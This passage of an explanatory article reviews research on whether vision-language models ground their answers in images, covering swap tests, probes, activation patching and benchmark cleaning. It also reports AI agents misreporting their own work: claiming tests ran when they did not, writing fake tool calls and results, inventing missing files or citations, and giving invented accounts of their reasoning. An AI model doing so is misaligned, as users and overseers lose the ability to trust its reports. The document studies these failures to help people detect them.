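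The results varied greatly by finding. The classifiers and the three models that used their images changed 67–92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). Three of these four systems changed only 2–6% of their correct answers about atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. A doctor who saw one of those three handle pneumonia well would learn little about how it handles atelectasis.

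Lotfinia and colleagues also edited X-rays by blacking out the region that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. This changed 18–34% of the correct answers from the three models that used their images, while a black rectangle of the same size in a far corner changed 3–10%. The marked region therefore affected the models' answers, but most correct answers stayed the same without it. Two radiologists who read blacked-out X-rays also kept most of their correct answers, with one changing 38% and the other 13%. Other parts of an X-ray often contain evidence of the same disease, so an answer that stays the same after this edit can still be based on the image.

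### Questions that no model answered without the image

Asadi and colleagues cleaned existing benchmarks with a procedure they call B-Clean. They ran GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on each benchmark without images and deleted every question that at least one model answered correctly. About a quarter of each benchmark remained, and they then scored the models on those questions with images.

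A model that ignores its images and always gives the same answer to the same question would score zero on these questions, because it has already gotten them all wrong. But the models choose their words partly at random, so a second attempt can succeed where the first failed. Suppose a model ignores images and has probability p of answering a given question correctly on each attempt. The question survives that model's own filter with probability 1 − p, and the model then gets it right with probability p. Averaged over the benchmark,

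expected score on surviving questions = (m − average of p²) / (1 − m)

where m is the average of p, or the model's accuracy without images. The average of p² can't be less than m², so the expected score can't exceed m. It reaches m only if the model is equally likely to get every question right, which is implausible. A more realistic model might know some answers from the text and guess the rest. The filter would remove all the questions it knew, and it would score about as well as random guessing on those that remained.

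This limit assumes that questions the other two models missed are no easier for this one, and that attaching an image doesn't otherwise change the model's behavior, such as by making it less likely to refuse. The table compares the limit with the actual scores. The figures for random guessing on two of the benchmarks come from the papers that introduced them, *MMMU-Pro* (2024) and *MicroVQA* (2025). MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert-level medical questions, has five options per question.

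| Benchmark and questions kept | Model | Random guessing | Limit if images are ignored | Actual score with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (428) | GPT-5.1 | 25% | 48% | 67.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 50% | 68.2% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 25% | 45% | 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (514) | GPT-5.1 | 20% | 44% | 41.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% | 49% | 39.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 20% | 38% | 52.3% |
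| MicroVQA (240) | GPT-5.1 | 22% | 44% | 15.4% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 45% | 22.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 32% | 23.2% |

On MMMU-Pro, all three models scored at least 18 points above the limit, so they must have used the images for many of these academic questions. On MedXpertQA-MM, only Gemini 3 Pro clearly used the images. The other two scored well above random guessing but below the limit. They probably used some images, but the scores don't prove it. On the microscope images of MicroVQA, no model did noticeably better than random guessing, as expected of models that ignored the images.

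But the images did help GPT-5.1 on the full MicroVQA benchmark, where they raised its score by 18 points. With images, it answered roughly 641 questions correctly. Only 37 of those were among the 240 questions kept after cleaning, and the other 604 were among the 802 removed. Without images, it had answered 456 questions correctly, all of them among those removed. Images therefore added about 148 correct answers on the removed questions, or 80% of the total gain. GPT-5.1 was set to reason harder when it had the images, but the researchers found on selected datasets that this setting made no significant difference. One model may need the image to answer a question that another can answer from the wording alone.

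The surviving MicroVQA questions may also just be very hard. In the *MicroVQA* paper, biologists scored only 50% on the full benchmark. Biomedical experts who examined 30 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers attributed half of its errors to misinterpreting the images.

Some surviving questions may have wrong answer keys, because a model that reads the image correctly will still fail a mislabeled question. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a set of pictures chosen because an earlier model had failed on them. In a sample of 598, two automated judges agreed that 23% of the labels were wrong. MicroVQA probably has fewer wrong answer keys, since the expert who wrote each question also checked the final version. Still, a low score on cleaned questions is much weaker evidence that a model ignores images than a high score is that it uses them.

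The doctor can conclude from MMMU-Pro that leading models can use images, but not that they use X-rays. The models' good results on academic diagrams likewise didn't carry over to the hardest microscope images.

### Editing out one part

A model can use most of an image and still invent a detail. To measure this in *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed one essential part, such as a kettle's spout or a bicycle's handlebar, from ordinary objects in 452 photographs. They asked nine models whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. They also asked about the unedited photographs to check that each model could recognize the part when it was there.

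The models answered correctly for 94–100% of the original photographs but only 40–70% of the edited ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest on the edited ones (70%), followed by Qwen3.8 Omni Flash (60%) and Claude Sonnet 5.5 (54%). GPT-6.1 Sol scored 47%. Three people answered the same questions without knowing which photographs had been edited, and they answered correctly for 98% of the edited ones. All nine models failed to notice the same 73 missing parts, and when they were wrong, they more often described the missing part as "clearly visible" than as "hard to see".

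A model that ignored the photographs would report a part as missing equally often in the edited and original versions. Gemini 3.8 Flash reported a part as missing in 70% of the edited photographs and 3% of the originals, a difference of 67 points. The difference for the weakest model, MiMo v2.6 Pro, was 36 points. The photographs clearly influenced the answers, but the models often relied on what such an object usually has. The researchers chose parts that an object can't work without, so the models probably did this more often than they would for less predictable details.

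The question might have suggested that the part was there, so the researchers also asked five of the models to list every part they could see, using a prompt that named no parts. The models omitted a part 10–14% of the time when it was present and 51–80% of the time when it had been removed. After correcting for ordinary omissions, the researchers found that the models ranked in the same order as before.

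The researchers also gave the models a simulated but accurate report that an object detector had not found the part. On average, the models answered correctly for 51% of the edited photographs without the report, 58% when the report came before the question, and 66% when it came after their first answer, along with a request to reconsider. Even then, the models repeated 44–85% of their initial errors.

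These errors may occur because the absence never registers inside the model, or because it registers but the model's expectation about the object overrides it. To compare these explanations, the researchers examined Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model that answered correctly for only 29% of the edited photographs. They trained a probe on its internal activations to distinguish edited photographs from originals. The probe scored between 0.89 and 0.94 in almost every layer, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's own answers scored 0.82 when it gave them without reasoning first. The model therefore contained information about the edit that it didn't fully use in its answers.

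Changing the prompt or the model's activations also shifted its answers. Telling the model that it was "a careful visual inspector" and should work step by step raised its success on edited photographs from 29% to 46%. Adding a suitable pattern of numbers to its activations raised success on a held-out set from 28% to 65%, but the model then reported 22% of the parts in the original photographs as missing, up from 3%.

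These results fit the idea that expectation overrides the evidence, but they don't establish it. The probe may have detected traces of the editing software instead of the missing part. In a further check, the probe did just as well using a part of the photograph far from the edit. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They also had no access to the activations of the other nine models.

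This suggests that even if the doctor confirms that the X-ray uploaded, the model may describe something that X-rays almost always show but this one lacks. Replacing the whole X-ray with another might not reveal the error.

### A false sentence about a visible image

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an early mistake in that reasoning can influence the answer even when the image contradicts it. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) began the model's reasoning with one false sentence about the image, such as one giving the wrong color for a bathroom wall, and let the model continue with the image still available. They tested ten open-weight models on 3,000 questions about everyday scenes, charts, and math problems presented as pictures.

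The analysis included only questions that the model had answered correctly both without an inserted sentence and with a true one. On everyday scenes, accuracy was 94% with a neutral sentence about examining the image carefully. With a false sentence, accuracy fell to 50%, and the models gave the answer implied by the false sentence 46% of the time. The models recovered the right answer on only 48% of the questions they had originally answered with more than 99% probability, so uncertainty about the picture doesn't explain the drop.

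Gemma-4-26B recovered on 84% of everyday scenes, while ERNIE-4.5-VL recovered on 16%. Recovery averaged 69% on charts and 78% on math problems, where a false number is more likely to clash with the rest of the problem. Average recovery rose from 50% to 86% when the researchers replaced the everyday scene with a written description containing the same fact, so the models corrected false statements much less reliably when the evidence was visual.

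Recovery also depended on where the false sentence came from. When it came from the user instead of the model's own reasoning, Kimi-VL's recovery rate on everyday scenes rose from 17% to 64%, but Gemma-4-26B's fell from 84% to 37%. So a model that usually recovers from a false sentence in its own reasoning may still accept one from the user. If the doctor writes "I can see the pneumonia here, can you confirm?", agreement from such a model would be poor evidence that the X-ray shows pneumonia.

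These failures don't seem to come from weaker attention to the image, where attention means how strongly a model's computations draw on each part of its input. Models usually attended to the image about as strongly when they accepted the false sentence as when they corrected it, and artificially increasing that attention changed recovery by less than 5 percentage points. Training on examples of successful correction worked better, raising one model's recovery from 61% to 88% and another's from 70% to 85%.

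Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, found a similar problem by swapping images. After a model had reasoned about one picture, they replaced it with a similar one that had a different right answer and added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the model's reasoning. The largest model, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, answered 89% of the questions about the substituted pictures correctly when it started afresh, but only 34% after a swap. When the user told it in a new message to check again, accuracy recovered to 85%.

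A model that can read an image can therefore still fail to use it because of text the model has already written. This matters if the doctor notices the failed upload and attaches the X-ray in the same conversation, where the invented description is still part of the model's input. The results from Shi and colleagues give some reason to expect that the model would use the new X-ray, since it would arrive with a new message from the doctor. Neither experiment tested this situation, but starting a new conversation avoids the problem.

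### What models report about their own reliance

Asking the model whether it used the X-ray would be much simpler. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) tested how well models can answer such questions in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*. They gave ten models part of the available information and asked each one to answer, to predict what it would answer with the rest, and to judge whether it already had enough. They then supplied the rest and compared each model's new answer with its prediction.

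The tasks were choosing a film's genres from its plot summary and poster, two kinds of math problem that came as both text and a picture, and driving questions based on two sets of camera views. The researchers calculated rates for each combination of model and missing input, and the table gives the median for each task:

| Task | Answers the models predicted would change | Answers that did change |
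|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Maximum flow through a network | 0% | 34.4% |
| Driving questions | 1.8% | 28.7% |
| Whether a function is even or odd | 0% | 7.4% |

Across all four tasks, the models predicted too few changes in 78 of 80 combinations. In the other two, no answers changed. The error is more understandable on the math problems, because the text and the picture contained the same information, so removing one should have made no difference.

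The film result depends partly on a strict rule that counted any difference in the set of genres as a change. A looser rule lowered the rate to 63%, still far above the prediction. The prompt also told models that it was normal to repeat their answer if the missing input would add nothing. Removing that hint for two models raised their predicted rate on films from 10% to 32%, but the prediction was still too low in most cases.

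The models' answers depended on their inputs more than the models had predicted. These results count against the accuracy of self-reports, but they are fairly encouraging about grounding, because a model must be using new information if that information changes many of its answers.

The models' warnings were more useful on the driving questions than on the film questions. When a model reported that its information about a film was insufficient, the missing input changed its answer 78% of the time. That is only slightly better than the 70% expected from choosing films at random, and the models warned about only 14% of the answers that changed. On the driving questions, the warnings were almost always right and covered 59% of the changes. A warning on a driving question therefore deserves attention, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the model has enough information.

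The researchers also gave models both inputs and asked which answer each would have supported alone. For films, the models' reports implied that neither the text nor the poster alone would have been enough for 14% of answers. When the researchers tested each input separately, the figure was 38%. The driving task gave a more favorable result. Human annotators had marked which cameras showed the evidence, and when a model's account pointed to one set of cameras, that set was correct 97% of the time. But there were only 55 driving questions, and identifying where the evidence is doesn't prove that the answer depended on it.

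Models' confidence is no better a guide to whether a correct answer depends on the relevant part of an X-ray. Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the marked region and compared the correct answers that changed with those that didn't. Qwen3-VL-32B had been less confident in the answers that changed, assigning them an average probability of 82%, compared with 94% for the rest.

A self-report can still suggest what to test. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes a method for identifying the visual features a model cites as evidence, editing them out of the image and repeating the question. If the doctor's model cites a hazy area in the lower right lung, someone could remove that area from the image and see whether the diagnosis changes. An unchanged diagnosis might still be reasonable if other signs of pneumonia remain.

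### A swap test for one user

The doctor could run a swap test with X-rays that a radiologist has already checked. Each test uses two X-rays, one with pneumonia and one with clear lungs, and the doctor asks the same question about both, including any mention of symptoms. The model passes if it is right about both.

A model that ignores the X-rays can pass only by luck. If it answers "pneumonia" with probability q each time, its chance of being right about both X-rays is q(1 − q), which is at most 25%. A grounded model that reads each X-ray correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would pass 81% of the time. Each pass multiplies the odds that the model is grounded by at least 0.81 / 0.25, or about 3.2, and each failure multiplies them by about a quarter or less.

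Passing such a test is far more informative than an ordinary correct reading. If the fabrication had cut the doctor's confidence that the model's readings depend on the input to 32%, as in an earlier example, three passes in a row would raise it to 94%. It took at least eight confirmed ordinary readings in a row to bring it back to 90%.

A longer test can also limit how often the model fails. If the true failure rate is f, the probability of no failures in 60 independent swaps is (1 − f)⁶⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

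f = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049

If the model passes all 60 swaps, the doctor can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 5% of such pairs. One failure would raise that limit to about 8%. Ten swaps without a failure would show only that the rate is below 26%, and lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 swaps without a failure.

The doctor should expect some failures even from a grounded model, because one that reads about 90% of individual X-rays correctly would misread at least one X-ray in about 11 of the 60 pairs, and so fail those pairs. A perfect result would be evidence of accurate reading as well as grounding. The doctor can check whether any failures are concentrated in subtle cases, which would suggest misreading, or include obvious ones, which would be more worrying.

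Each X-ray needs a new conversation, so that the model's earlier answer can't influence the next one. The two X-rays in a pair should come from the same kind of machine, because hospitals often use portable machines for sicker patients, and a model could pass by recognizing the machine instead of the disease. The test needs to change the X-ray rather than just reword the question, because a model that ignores the image may also answer reworded questions consistently. *PSF-Med* (2026) found that MedGemma-27B's answers agreed with those it gave without visual information 84–89% of the time, and suggests that this may partly explain why rewording seldom changed its answers.

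The 5% limit applies only to the kind of input the doctor tested. Sixty swaps between pneumonia and clear lungs do not set a limit for atelectasis, where three of the four systems that used their images hardly changed their answers. They also do not set one for blurred X-rays, for a later version of the model, or for children if all the test patients were adults.

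## Measurements inside the model

In a swap test, the doctor sees only the input X-rays and the model's answers. Researchers who can read a model's activations can also compare them across two runs that produced the same words. This matters for the common-process argument, which infers from two similar descriptions that the model produced them in the same way.

### How a probe works

A vision-language model processes its input through a stack of layers, usually several dozen. It divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and pictures into patches. At each layer it computes thousands of numbers for every token and patch. To find out whether these activations differ between a real picture and a blank one, researchers train a probe:

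1. They ask the model 1,000 questions with the real pictures attached, then the same questions with blank pictures.
2. They save the activations from one layer at one position, such as the last token of the question, and label each set "real" or "blank".
3. They train a simple classifier on most of these labeled examples.
4. They test the classifier on the examples they held back, then repeat the procedure for the other layers.

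The classifier is usually logistic regression, which calculates

P(blank) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, and w·h is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. Training adjusts w and the constant b until the probabilities fit the labels. A probe with thousands of weights could memorize its training examples, so only its accuracy on the held-back examples counts. With equal numbers of real and blank pictures, guessing would be right 50% of the time.

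A probe's high accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. The probe is a separate program, and the model's later layers may ignore what it reads. To show that a model uses some information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. A probe can also detect something other than what researchers intended. The one in the MissingBench-Verified study, for example, may have detected traces of photo editing.

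### Nine models and a black image

Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, tested nine open-weight models on the same 1,000 questions about photographs, then replaced every photograph with a plain black image. In every model, a probe at the best layer distinguished black images from real ones with at least 99% accuracy. In eight of the nine, probes reached 99.6% at every layer. As a check, the researchers gave random labels to activations from three of the models, and no probe scored above 53%.

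Yet Qwen3-VL-32B fabricated answers to 1.1% of the questions about black images, and Molmo2-4B to 99.4%. Near-perfect probe accuracy therefore doesn't predict whether a model will fabricate. The probes' task was also easy, because a black image's input values are very different from an ordinary image's. Hong and Quan conclude only that the fabrications don't come from a failure to detect the blank image.

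They then used three measures to find out whether the black image affected what each model was likely to write. Latent Anomaly Detection (LAD) uses six fixed sentences that acknowledge a problem, such as "The image is completely black." Let S be the average log-probability per token that the model gives a sentence. Then

LAD = largest value of [S(sentence | black image, question) − S(sentence | real image, question)]

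Hong and Quan count the black image as detected if LAD is above 1.5. At that level, at least one of the sentences has become about 4.5 times as probable per token.

The Visual Necessity Score (VNS) measures how far the black image shifts the model's predictions in general. At each position in the response, the researchers calculate

sum over tokens of P(token | real image) × log [P(token | real image) / P(token | black image)]

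and then average the 30% of positions with the highest values. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 90% and "no" 10% when it has the photograph. If the black image lowers "yes" to 50%, the value is 0.37. If it lowers "yes" to 20%, the value is 1.15. The cutoff is 1.0, so even a sizable shift can fall below it.

The Competition Score (CS) compares the model's response to the black image with the acknowledging sentence that gained the most probability:

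CS = S(response | black image, question) − S(acknowledging sentence | black image, question)

Earlier versions of the paper treated any positive CS as a sign of fabrication. But a model's own response is almost always more probable than a fixed sentence, even when the response is a refusal, so the rule counted 4,299 refusals as fabrications. In the current version, another language model judges whether each response answered or refused, and CS only describes the margin. This cut the largest category from 75.9% of cases to 28.1%:

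| Category (and the paper's name for it) | LAD | VNS | Response to the black image | Share of 9,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected the blank and fabricated ("Visual Sycophancy") | Above 1.5 | Above 1.0 | Answered | 28.1% |
| Text shortcut ("Language Shortcut") | Above 1.5 | 1.0 or less | Either | 18.6% |
| Did not detect the blank ("Perceptual Blindness") | 1.5 or less | Any | Either | 5.6% |
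| Refused ("Robust Refusal") | Above 1.5 | Above 1.0 | Refused | 47.8% |

The categories are less clear-cut than their names suggest. Molmo2-4B accounts for 86% of the cases classed as failures to detect the blank, yet probes can detect the blank from its activations almost perfectly. In those cases the information was present but barely affected how likely the model was to acknowledge the blank. The models also refused in 505 of the 1,672 text-shortcut cases. Moving the VNS cutoff from 0.5 to 2.0 raises the text-shortcut share from 7% to 48%.

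The total number of fabrications doesn't depend on the cutoffs. The models fabricated in 4,190 of the 9,000 cases, or 47%. In 60% of those fabrications, the black image had clearly shifted both LAD and VNS, but the model answered anyway. Two people classified a sample of the responses without seeing the scores. They agreed on 25 from this group, 20 of which gave a direct answer with no hint of a problem. In one example, a model answered that some fruit probably came from a grocery store, both with the photograph and with the black image. With the black image, it cited a grocery bag as evidence.

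### Fabrication and accuracy across models

The doctor needs to compare how often a model fabricates with how accurate it is on real pictures, and Hong and Quan's results also make this possible. The table includes a larger Llama model that they tested separately.

| Model | Fabricated on black images | Detected the blank and fabricated | Accuracy with real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 91.0% | 71.8% | 66.9% |
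| Molmo2-4B | 99.4% | 31.9% | 71.3% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 45.8% | 34.3% | 69.9% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 76.4% | 48.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.8% | 25.5% | 72.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40.4% | 40.1% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.7% | 3.9% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.1% | 0.9% | 75.8% |

Pixtral-12B and the Qwen3-VL models are at opposite extremes. The black image clearly affected Pixtral's predictions, but only 2 of its 1,000 responses acknowledged it. For the two Qwen3-VL models, 93% and 98% of responses were classified as refusals. Hong and Quan suspect that a change in the later stages of training explains the difference between Qwen3-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, though the generations also differ in other ways.

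The researchers report that larger models of the same generation more often detect the blank image but still fabricate. This was true of both families, but total fabrication rose with size only in Llama. Qwen2.5-VL's total fell slightly with size because its text-shortcut cases nearly disappeared. When the researchers replaced the black image with random noise, the total fell from 68% to 9%. They also ran both largest models in a compressed form, which could have affected the results. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will fabricate.

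The models that refused more often were somewhat more accurate with real images. Across the original nine, the rank correlation was 0.63, where 1 is a perfect match. But the differences in accuracy were small. In a straight-line fit, a model that always fabricates scores about 5 points lower than one that never does, and with only nine models, even that gap could be chance. Molmo2-4B, which fabricated almost every time, had exactly average accuracy.

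In a failed experiment, Hong and Quan trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to prefer its responses to real photographs over its responses to black images. They had chosen the examples with their old, mistaken rule, so many of the responses they trained it to avoid were probably refusals. Its fabrication rate on black images rose from 46% to almost 100%, while its accuracy with real images fell by only one point. Inferring a large loss of accuracy from the new fabrications would therefore have been a mistake.

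### Consequences for the common-process argument

Molmo2-4B is a good test of the common-process argument because it answered nearly every question whether or not it had a real picture. A probe could still separate the two conditions almost perfectly from the model's activations, so similar wording doesn't show that the processing was similar. But the difference in activations might not affect the answer, since a model could retain some information about the picture at every layer and still answer from the question alone. The probe results weaken the argument for distrust, although they don't show that any correct answer was based on the picture.

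VNS comes closer to measuring grounding because it measures an effect on the output. If a high VNS roughly indicates that a model is using the image, the doctor can estimate a likelihood ratio from the figures. Among the cases where LAD counted the blank as detected, the models fabricated in 37% of those with a high VNS and 70% of those with a low one. This gives a likelihood ratio of 0.53, which would lower the doctor's confidence in grounding from 90% to 83%.

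The true drop is probably smaller, because refusals make fabrication look rarer in the high-VNS group. A refusal raises VNS by moving the model's predictions from an answer to an apology, so refusals tend to fall in that group. A high VNS can also reflect a change of wording that leaves the answer the same, as in the fruit example.

### Looking for the failure when the picture is present

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for ungrounded answers in activations recorded with the picture attached. To train a probe, they needed examples of answers that used the picture and answers that didn't, but nobody can identify these from the answers alone. They therefore asked each question again without the picture and compared the two responses:

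- They labeled the original answer "mirage-like" if both responses gave the same answer in similar words. Their measure of similarity, the cosine of the two word counts, had to exceed 0.7, where 1 means the same words in the same proportions.
- They labeled it "non-mirage-like" if the model, without the picture, expressed uncertainty because of the missing picture or declined to answer.
- They left the answer out if the model responded both times but with a different answer or substantially different wording.

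A probe trained on these labels might learn only which topics or phrases go with each label. To reduce this risk, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times, then kept pairs in which two versions of the same question, about the same picture, received opposite labels. They also trained a classifier on only the words and two-word phrases in the answer. If it did as well as the probes, the probes might be detecting only wording.

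The table gives results for probes trained on the matched pairs. The probes use the main stream of activations that passes from layer to layer. VQA-RAD is a set of questions about radiology images, and the combined results also include MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA.

| Model and questions | Plain probe | Difference probe | Word-based classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, VQA-RAD | 75.0% | 97.4% | 61.9% |
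| Ovis2.5-2B, all three sets | 72.2% | 91.8% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-32B-VL, VQA-RAD | 72.0% | 96.0% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-32B-VL, all three sets | 61.2% | 77.4% | 52.2% |

The plain probe beat the word-based classifier by 7 to 13 points, which is some evidence of a signal beyond the wording. The lead may be inflated, because the researchers tried three ways of averaging the activations and reported whichever scored best on the test, an advantage the word-based classifier didn't have. The samples were also small, with only 164 matched examples for Ovis. When the researchers trained on all their labeled examples instead of matched pairs, the word-based classifier scored higher, with 76% to the probe's 71% for Ovis and 73% to 59% for Qwen.

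The difference probe did far better, but its input may have revealed the label. That input is the activations with the picture minus the activations without it, mostly averaged over the words of each response. Two nearly identical responses should produce similar activations, while an answer and a refusal should produce very different ones. The researchers assigned the labels by making the same comparison between responses. The word-based classifier can't rule out this explanation because it was given only one of the two responses, and a fairer test would have given it both.

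A more basic problem is that the labels record whether two answers agree, not whether the first one used the picture. Suppose the doctor's question mentions a fever and a cough, and the X-ray clearly shows pneumonia. A model that reads the X-ray perfectly might give the same diagnosis without it, and its grounded answer would then be labeled mirage-like. The plain probe may therefore be detecting how readily the model answers a particular wording, with or without a picture. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are approximate and their evidence is correlational.

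They also propose that the same behavior has two causes. With "textual biases", the model takes a text shortcut and ignores the picture. With "spurious images", the question leads the model to form internal activations like those a real picture would produce, and the model answers from them. To measure how much the text helps, they calculate a Prior Harnessing Index:

log P(correct answer | question) − log P(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

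For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, so the questions made the correct answers more probable. On VQA-RAD it was −0.41. GPT-5-mini classified 98% of the mirage-like examples in VQA-RAD as needing the picture, compared with 58% in MMMU-Pro and 50% in MedXpertQA. Because the text seems to help so little with the radiology questions, the researchers suspect that spurious images influence the answers.

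If the researchers' hypothesis of two causes is right, removing hints from the doctor's question would stop text shortcuts but not invented pictures. Nobody has found such a picture in the activations, and one test failed to support the hypothesis. The researchers thought that probes did worse on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA because those sets mixed the two causes. But accuracy stayed at about 60% when they trained separate probes on questions that seemed to need the picture and questions that didn't.

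### Changing the activations

Experiments that alter activations can show what a probe can't. The usual method is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a version with three runs. One is normal, one adds enough noise to the picture's activations to reduce accuracy to chance, and one keeps the noise but restores a single component to its normal value. Then

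indirect effect = Δ(restored) − Δ(noisy)

where Δ is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for an incorrect one. Suppose noise lowers Δ from 4 to 0, and restoring one layer's output raises it to 3. The indirect effect is 3, so that component carries much of the visual information that the answer depends on.

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 493 pictures of familiar objects in the wrong color, such as a blue banana. Depending on the model, the answer matched the color in the picture rather than the usual color in 58–96% of cases. Probes could read the pictured color about equally well whether the model answered "blue" or "yellow", so the information was available even when the model didn't use it.

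The researchers then copied activations from a run with a yellow banana into the run with the blue one, at a middle layer. Replacing the activations at every position changed the answer from the picture's color to the usual one in 60–84% of cases. That was almost guaranteed, because the later layers no longer received anything from the blue banana. The more revealing result was that replacing only the picture's activations had nearly the same effect in most models, changing 51–84% of answers, while replacing only the question's activations changed 0–2%. The later layers must have been getting the color from the picture's activations.

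This is a swap test inside the model, and it is better evidence of grounding than any probe. When these models correctly answered "blue", the answer depended on the picture, even though text alone would suggest a different color. Everyday colors are much easier to read than chest X-rays, so the finding shows only that such models can base an answer on the image.

Two studies from October 2026 examined the opposite case, in which a model has the picture but answers wrongly. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) asked two models about the color, material or shape of objects in photographs. Their probe read the activations of the picture's patches, which these models process before the question, so it couldn't have taken the answer from the question's wording. It found evidence for the right answer in 84% of the errors by LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70% of those by Qwen2.5-VL-7B.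 After allowing for the probe's mistakes, the researchers estimated the shares to be at least 77.5% and 61%.

They also made the models attend more strongly to the object in question. This corrected 25% of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of those where it hadn't, so some of the unused information was usable. But the researchers had to supply the object's location, and most of the errors remained. If a probe found signs of pneumonia in the activations, that would not show the doctor that the model's diagnosis was based on them.

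Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, asked three models yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a photograph. Zhang converted the activations of the models' middle layers directly into answers and found the right one in 68–91% of their errors. Patching those layers almost never corrected the final answer, so Zhang concluded that the answer readable in them did not drive the output.

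The experiment doesn't support that conclusion well. Zhang copied activations only from questions with the opposite correct answer. If a model had wrongly answered "no", for example, the copied activations came from a question whose correct answer was "no", so they would probably reinforce the error even if the middle layers controlled the answer.

The answers read from the middle layers may not reflect the photographs either. When the model erred and the correct answer was "yes", those layers gave "yes" 95–100% of the time, but when the correct answer was "no", they gave "no" less than 5% of the time. Layers that favored "yes" regardless of the photograph would produce the same pattern.

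### Computed and invented explanations

Models that work only with text can also fabricate, by describing a calculation they never did. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers broke Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations into features, patterns that correspond to recognizable concepts, and mapped how some features affected others as the model answered. They could test a map by changing a feature. When the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, replacing its "Texas" features with "California" ones changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento.

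Claude's written explanations of its arithmetic were sometimes accurate and sometimes invented. For a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64. For the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes described a calculation that they found no trace of. When the user suggested an answer, Claude sometimes worked backward from it to find steps that would lead there. These explanations can look equally convincing, so this is another case of similar outputs coming from different processes, here within a single model.

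A model can invent an explanation even when it did compute the answer. When asked to add 36 and 59, Claude used two parallel paths, one that estimated the total and one that worked out the last digit. It gave the right answer, 95, but when asked how, it described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. A user who concluded from this false explanation that Claude had guessed would be mistaken. A fabricated account of how a model reached an answer is weaker evidence against the answer than against the account.

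The researchers also found a mechanism that helps explain why Claude sometimes makes up facts. By default, a circuit in the model makes Claude likely to say that it lacks enough information. Features for familiar names suppress that circuit, so Claude answers questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines to answer about an unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, Claude claimed that Batkin plays chess. Claude can make the same kind of error without intervention when it recognizes a name but has no other information about the person.

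In this mechanism, the decision to answer is at least partly separate from the process that finds the answer. A fault in the decision can therefore cause a fabrication while leaving Claude's answers about Michael Jordan as reliable as before. A vision-language model might fabricate for a similar reason, if a familiar request such as "describe this chest X-ray" suppressed a default refusal. This is a guess, because the experiments didn't involve pictures.

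Anthropic notes that its method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. The missing cosine calculation might therefore have happened where the researchers couldn't see it. In 2025, tracing a prompt of a few dozen words took a person several hours. The doctor can't do this with a commercial model, because only the developer has access to its activations.

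## Reported fabrications by text models and agents

Many users can read a record of what an AI agent did, though few can inspect a model's activations. An agent uses tools, which are programs that open files, run code, search the web or send email. The model writes a request (a "tool call"), and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result. Suppose the doctor asks an agent to compare today's X-ray with last year's, which the agent has to fetch from the hospital's archive. If the agent reports that the lungs look clearer without fetching the older X-ray, it has fabricated the comparison.

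Agents also report on their own work. "I ran the tests and they pass" is a claim about the code and about what the agent did. If the agent never ran the tests, it has fabricated an action, but the code may still work.

### What the model lacked

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them reports that when a prompt refers to a file nobody attached or an earlier conversation that never happened, the model sometimes invents the missing material instead of asking for it.

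In other cases the model has no way to run code. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that earlier Claude models, when asked to run code in this situation, often wrote out both a tool call and its result, as if a program had really run.

A model can also cite a source that doesn't exist. The best-known examples are court decisions that chatbots made up and lawyers then cited in their filings. Anthropic classes an invented citation as an error about the world, and responding as if a missing attachment were there as an error about the model's own situation. Anyone can look up a citation, but they need a record of the session to check whether a file arrived.

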